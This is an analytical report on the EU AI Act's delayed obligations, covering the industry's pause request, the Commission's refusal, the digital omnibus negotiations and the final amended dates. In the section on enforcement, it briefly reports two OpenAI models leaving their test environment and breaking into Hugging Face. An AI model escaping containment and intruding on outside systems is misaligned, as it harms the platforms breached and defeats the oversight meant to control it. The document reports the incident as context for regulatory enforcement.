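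Interviews with companies support the same view. The policy brief *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025) concluded that companies struggled most with overlapping EU laws, and that the AI Act itself was not the main obstacle. This matches Ericsson's complaint about AI in radio equipment. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation*, a study with almost the same title, drew on 15 interviews and a workshop, which is enough to identify problems but not to measure how common they are.

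Zenner and Hallensleben had a more political objection. They feared a significant delay would show the EU had lost confidence in its own law, particularly since the US government had reportedly asked the EU to stop enforcing it. They also thought delay without a compelling reason would prolong legal uncertainty for European AI companies. Instead, they proposed helping companies comply, with a single package of guidance and checklists for smaller businesses and possibly a central EU agency to enforce digital laws. But Zenner also told Andrews that his employer Axel Voss and others had warned during the negotiations on the Act that its deadlines were too short.

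A pause would leave the people the Act is meant to protect without some of its safeguards for longer. Under the July proposal, the duties on software that screens job applicants or assesses borrowers would have started in August 2028. Until then, data protection and equality laws would still have applied, but the Act's requirements on testing, documentation and human oversight would not. More than 50 organisations, including Access Now and the European consumer organisation BEUC, wrote in July 2025 to oppose any delay or reopening of the law. Kroet and Genovese report in *Draghi calls for pause to AI Act to gauge risks* that the organisations said there was no "credible evidence" that deregulation was necessary or would work. The businesses did not discuss in their letter what people would lose during the two years.

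### Does the Act explain Europe's lag in AI?

Draghi gave the campaign its most prominent support in his September speech, although he asked for less than the July signatories had. He said the first rules, including the bans, had taken effect without major complications. He wanted to pause only the stage covering high-risk systems, "until we better understand the drawbacks". Some drawbacks, such as overlaps with other laws, can be studied in advance, but others, such as the actual cost of compliance, are difficult to measure before anyone has to comply.

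In the same speech Draghi said the United States had produced 40 large foundation models in the previous year, China 15 and the EU three. The AI Act's duties cannot have caused this gap directly, because none of them applied in 2024. The prospect of the rules may have put developers off, but Draghi gave several other explanations. He said the GDPR had raised the cost of data for EU companies by about 20% compared with their American peers. Industrial electricity cost, on average, more than twice as much as in the United States, and companies still could not easily raise money and operate across all 27 member states.

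The difference in funding is especially large. American companies received about $194 billion in AI venture capital in 2025, roughly three quarters of the world total, compared with $15.8 billion for the EU, according to OECD figures cited by The Next Web. CERRE's *Charting a European path to competitiveness* (2026) identified low private spending on research and development as a key cause of Europe's lag. Much of that spending goes to established industries such as cars and chemicals.

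Europe's position also differs between developing AI and using it. The European Investment Bank surveyed more than 12,000 EU companies and over 800 American ones between April and July 2025, and found that 37% of the EU companies used generative AI, compared with 36% in the United States (EIB's *European firms show resilience, invest in green transition* (2025)). But 81% of the American companies that used AI did so in more than two activities, compared with 55% in the EU.

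In 2025 about 42% of Danish companies used AI, compared with about 5% of Romanian ones. The AI Act applies in both countries, so it cannot by itself explain the eightfold difference, which The Next Web attributes mainly to capital and skills. The Act could still slow adoption everywhere. The same article concludes that regulation is not the main thing slowing adoption but "is not nothing", and cites an OECD survey in which 26% of small and medium-sized businesses said they could not understand the digital rules they had to follow. Half of them named a shortage of skills as their main barrier.

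ECIPE (2025) found that restrictive regulation directly limits the uptake of digital technologies in the EU. Its measure covers both digital and non-digital rules, so the finding supports a broad review of regulation better than a delay to one law. The available cost figures are also broad and don't isolate the cost of the AI Act. AWS reported in 2026 that European businesses spent 42% of their technology budgets on compliance of all kinds (Amazon's *Majority of European businesses now use AI*). The European Investment Bank put the cost of bureaucracy at about 2% of turnover for small and medium-sized companies.

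By early 2026, the EU was preparing to delay part of the Act, but several analysts doubted that this would help Europe catch up. Funcas' *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026) called the delay understandable but argued that it would damage the EU's credibility as a rule-setter without giving Europe the scale or capital it lacked. Bruegel's *Deregulating artificial intelligence will not boost EU tech markets* (2026) argued that the Commission's plans, which would also weaken users' rights, were unlikely to close the gap with the United States.

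In his March 2026 interview with Bloomberg, Ekholm blamed Europe's slow networks and said that "Europe has elected to be a museum", as The Star reported. Draghi also counted advanced networks among the technologies on which AI depends. They matter most for AI that people use on the move, such as Ekholm's example of augmented reality glasses. Slow networks do less to explain why Europe trains so few large models, because training requires data centres, electricity and capital.

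Ekholm spoke after years of weak demand for 5G equipment, and Ericsson had announced about 1,600 job cuts in Sweden that January. He may be right about the networks despite his commercial interest. But the remedies he has urged on European regulators, more consolidation and more spending on technology, do not depend on when the AI Act applies.

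## The Commission's refusal and the digital omnibus

The European Commission rejected the companies' request on 4 July 2025, the day after they published it. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said at a briefing, "We have legal deadlines established in a legal text." He then listed the original dates, including August 2026 for the duties on high-risk systems (Foo, 2025).

The Commission was free to ask Parliament and the Council to change the dates at any time, so the legal deadlines don't explain its refusal to do so. Less than five months later it did ask them, but only for high-risk systems.

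### The general-purpose rules began on time

The Commission published the code of practice for general-purpose models on 10 July 2025, six days after the refusal and more than two months late. Providers had about three weeks before their duties began, as planned, on 2 August. The duties applied immediately to new models, but providers of models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

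The enforcement powers also took effect on schedule. On 31 July 2026 the Commission confirmed that it would start enforcing these rules on 2 August, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The AI Office, a part of the Commission, is responsible for enforcement. According to Gao's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), it can now demand technical documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, order the provider to correct problems, and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

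The AI Office may struggle to use these powers fully. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that its evaluation unit had 36 staff a few days before enforcement began. That July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, an MEP who helped steer the AI Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post, and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. With the two-year pause the companies wanted, providers of the most advanced models would have had no duty under the Act to report serious incidents until August 2027.

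### From conditional dates to fixed ones

The European Commission proposed the AI part of the digital omnibus on 19 November 2025. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) justifies moving the high-risk dates by the lack of harmonised standards, guidance and other compliance tools. Member states were also late in appointing the authorities that would supervise companies and the bodies that would assess products. The Commission warned that these delays could raise costs considerably and slow innovation.

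Under the proposal, the high-risk duties would start only after the Commission had formally decided that enough support was available, such as standards, common specifications or its own guidelines. Companies would then have a transition period of six months for systems listed in Annex III, such as recruitment software, and twelve months for AI in products regulated under Annex I. Without that decision, the duties would still start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products, as the Confederation of Swedish Enterprise's *EU pauses rules on high-risk AI* (2025) explained.

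If the Commission had declared the standards ready on 1 March 2027, the duties on recruitment software would have started on 1 September 2027, three months before the latest possible date. The start would have depended on the support that companies said they needed, but companies could have had as little as six months' notice. The Swedish confederation welcomed the proposal but told its members to prepare for several scenarios. The telecoms associations GSMA (2025) and Connect Europe called the proposal a "positive first step" and asked for simpler deadlines and quick adoption.

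Parliament and the Council both preferred fixed dates, so they made the Commission's two latest dates the only ones. The Council settled its position on 13 March 2026, and Parliament followed on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. Parliament said fixed dates would provide predictability and legal certainty. The disadvantage is that the duties will now start on those dates even if the standards are late again, and a further delay would need another amendment. The legislators asked the Commission to have the supporting documents ready in time.

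Negotiators found it harder to agree on products that other EU laws already regulate. Parliament wanted to move every law in Section A of Annex I to Section B, according to IPN's *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”*. That would have given radio equipment and medical devices the same treatment as cars and aircraft. A legal analysis on Mondaq reported that disagreement over Annex I delayed a deal that negotiators had expected in late April. The deal they reached in early May moved only machinery to Section B.

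Parliament approved the compromise on 16 June. The Brussels Times' *EU delays AI rules amid ban on controversial nudifier tools* reported 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, so support was much weaker than in March. The Council approved it on 29 June. The final law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July. If it had entered into force a week later, the original date of 2 August 2026 would have taken effect.

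Because of the delay, some systems will never have to meet the high-risk duties. If a high-risk system is on the market before the duties start, the Act applies to it only once its design changes significantly. The new law makes clear that a company needs to have sold just one unit of that type and model before the deadline. A company that first sells a recruitment program in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the same version without meeting the high-risk duties. The original Act had a similar rule, but companies now have 16 more months to use it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

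### What changed for radio equipment

Radio equipment stayed in Section A, so Ericsson did not get the exemption it had requested in August 2025. But the legislators changed the definition of "safety component", which had been the company's main concern, and added a clause that mentions radio spectrum.

A component now performs a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Under a new paragraph in Article 6, AI used solely for purposes such as performance optimisation or service efficiency is not a safety component, provided that its use is unrelated to safety. Under the following paragraph, however, such AI is still a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety.

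The energy-saving software in a base station seems to fit the new exclusion well, since its purpose is efficiency. But a regulator could still argue that the software endangers people if a fault in it blocks emergency calls. The amendment makes it harder to classify such software as high-risk but does not rule it out.

The clause on radio products changes the other condition for high-risk status under Annex I, that the product needs an assessment by an outside body. This condition is no longer met if the assessment is required solely because of risks other than those to health and safety, "in particular risks relating to the distribution of radio spectrum". This matters for radio equipment because the Radio Equipment Directive always lets manufacturers assess ordinary electrical safety themselves, but can require an outside body for the use of spectrum and for additional requirements such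 as cybersecurity and access to emergency services. The clause does not name cybersecurity, although a manufacturer could argue that it too is separate from health and safety. Access to emergency services is harder to separate from people's safety.

Manufacturers of radio products whose AI remains high-risk may get some relief later. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must adopt rules that limit particular duties under the AI Act where a sector law already gives equal or better protection. These rules could remove some overlap between cybersecurity requirements, but equivalent protection would be hard to show for the duties on training data and human oversight.

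Even the machinery industry got only a partial exemption, narrower than the one Ericsson had requested. The Commission must add requirements to the EU's machinery law that reflect the AI Act's high-risk rules, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Machine makers will mainly follow one law instead of two, but they will still have obligations on AI.

### Objections to the omnibus

Before the final negotiations began, Amnesty International, Access Now and 38 other civil society groups published an open letter asking the EU institutions to reject the omnibus altogether. They said the Commission had presented far-reaching changes as technical ones, without an impact assessment or adequate public consultation. They also argued that the delay would leave people without timely protection from high-risk systems such as biometric identification and AI in schools.

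The groups also objected to changes unrelated to the dates. The Commission wanted to stop requiring companies to register a system in a public database if they had concluded that it was not high-risk, even though its use was listed in Annex III. Another change would make it harder for equality bodies and other defenders of fundamental rights to obtain documents directly from companies. The groups said Parliament's plan for Annex I would weaken protection in medical AI and complicate the law by giving the Commission thirteen new powers to make further rules.

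The Commission does not appear to have answered the letter directly, but it had defended its procedure in the November proposal. It described the amendments as technical and said there were "no policy options that could meaningfully be tested and compared" in an impact assessment. A staff working document examined the costs and benefits instead. As evidence of consultation, the Commission cited 718 responses to three consultations in spring 2025, 513 responses to a call for evidence that autumn, and a panel of small businesses. It expected no change in the Act's effect on fundamental rights, because the omnibus would not change the substantive requirements for high-risk systems.

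The claim about policy options is unconvincing because the Commission had to choose between conditional and fixed dates, and Parliament and the Council later made the opposite choice. It could also have compared a six-month delay with a sixteen-month one. The consultation figures are a better answer, though the spring consultations were officially about an AI strategy, cybersecurity and data policy, with questions on simplification attached. The argument about fundamental rights does not account for people affected before December 2027, such as job applicants rejected before the human oversight requirement is in force.

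The critics got part of what they wanted. The final law keeps the registration duty, though with less information in the database, and most product laws stayed in Section A. But rights bodies must now request the documents from the authority that supervises the market, which can obtain them from the company, though they keep any powers they have under other laws to ask companies directly. The legislators also added a ban that the Commission had not proposed, on AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban starts on 2 December 2026.

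### The demand and the outcome

The companies behind the July 2025 letter got no delay for general-purpose models and part of the delay they wanted for high-risk systems. The last row concerns Ericsson's separate request.

| Rules | Original date | With a two-year pause | Now in law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2025 |
| Duties on high-risk systems, Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2028 | 2 December 2027 |
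| Duties on high-risk AI in products, Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2029 | 2 August 2028 |
| Exemption for AI in radio equipment | None | None | None, but a narrower definition of "safety component" and possible limits on individual duties |

The delay is 16 months for Annex III systems and 12 months for products, compared with the 24 months requested. Both are still much longer than the few extra months Kai Zenner and Sebastian Hallensleben had thought might be necessary.

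The Commission kept to Regnier's refusal for general-purpose models but not for high-risk systems. He had named August 2026 as the start of the high-risk duties, and the Commission later proposed to move that date. He had also said there would be no grace period, but the final law gave providers of generative AI systems on the market before 2 August 2026 four extra months to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content.

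The Commission can fairly say that it respected the legal deadlines until the legislators changed them. Regnier had also pointed to a simplification package later in the year, and Virkkunen had told ministers in June that a postponement was possible, so anyone following the debate closely had reason to doubt that the August 2026 deadline was final. But a company that took Regnier at his word may have paid for compliance work more than a year before it needed to.

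### Why the dates moved

The official explanation is that the standards and the national authorities were late, and there is good evidence for both. Gao, citing a briefing by Parliament's research service, reported that by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which body would be their single contact point for supervision. The deadline had been 2 August 2025. Companies in many countries would therefore have had trouble finding out whom to ask about the high-risk rules.

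The choice of which dates to move also fits this explanation. Legislators postponed the high-risk duties that depended on unfinished standards. They kept the duties for general-purpose models on schedule, and the code of practice for those models was ready before the duties began. This is also some evidence against the view that the United States dictated the change, since the US government had reportedly asked the EU to stop enforcing the Act, and the rules on general-purpose models affect American developers most directly. But American companies also benefit from the delay for high-risk systems, so this does not rule out some US influence.

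Business pressure is harder to separate from the late standards, because companies used the missing standards as their main argument. The law firm Morgan Lewis writes in *EU Approves Delays and Other Amendments to Certain EU AI Act Obligations* (2026) that the amendments "follow sustained industry pressure" and concern about late guidance. This describes the order of events but does not prove what caused the amendments. The Commission also reported many bilateral meetings with stakeholders in 2025, but its proposal does not list who asked for what.

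The EU's plans to simplify its rules predate the July letter. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement on the final vote, the Council of the EU traces the omnibus to October 2024, when EU leaders called for action on two reports about the European economy, one of them by Mario Draghi. The Commission began consultations in April 2025 and discussed digital simplification with member states in June. By then Poland and Czechia were already arguing for a delay. The companies therefore joined a process that governments and the Commission had already started.

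It could still have affected the decision to include a delay. Virkkunen was defending the original timetable in September 2025, and the Commission proposed to change it on 19 November. In between, Draghi called for a pause on the high-risk rules, the Danish minister called a pause legitimate, and the Commission collected its 513 responses. The public record does not show which of these mattered most, or whether officials had simply concluded that the standards would not be ready in time.

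Industry's influence is easier to suspect in the changes that late standards cannot explain, such as the narrower definition of "safety component" and the separate treatment of machinery. Ericsson had named machinery, telecoms and medical technology in its complaint about overlapping laws, but only machinery moved to Section B.
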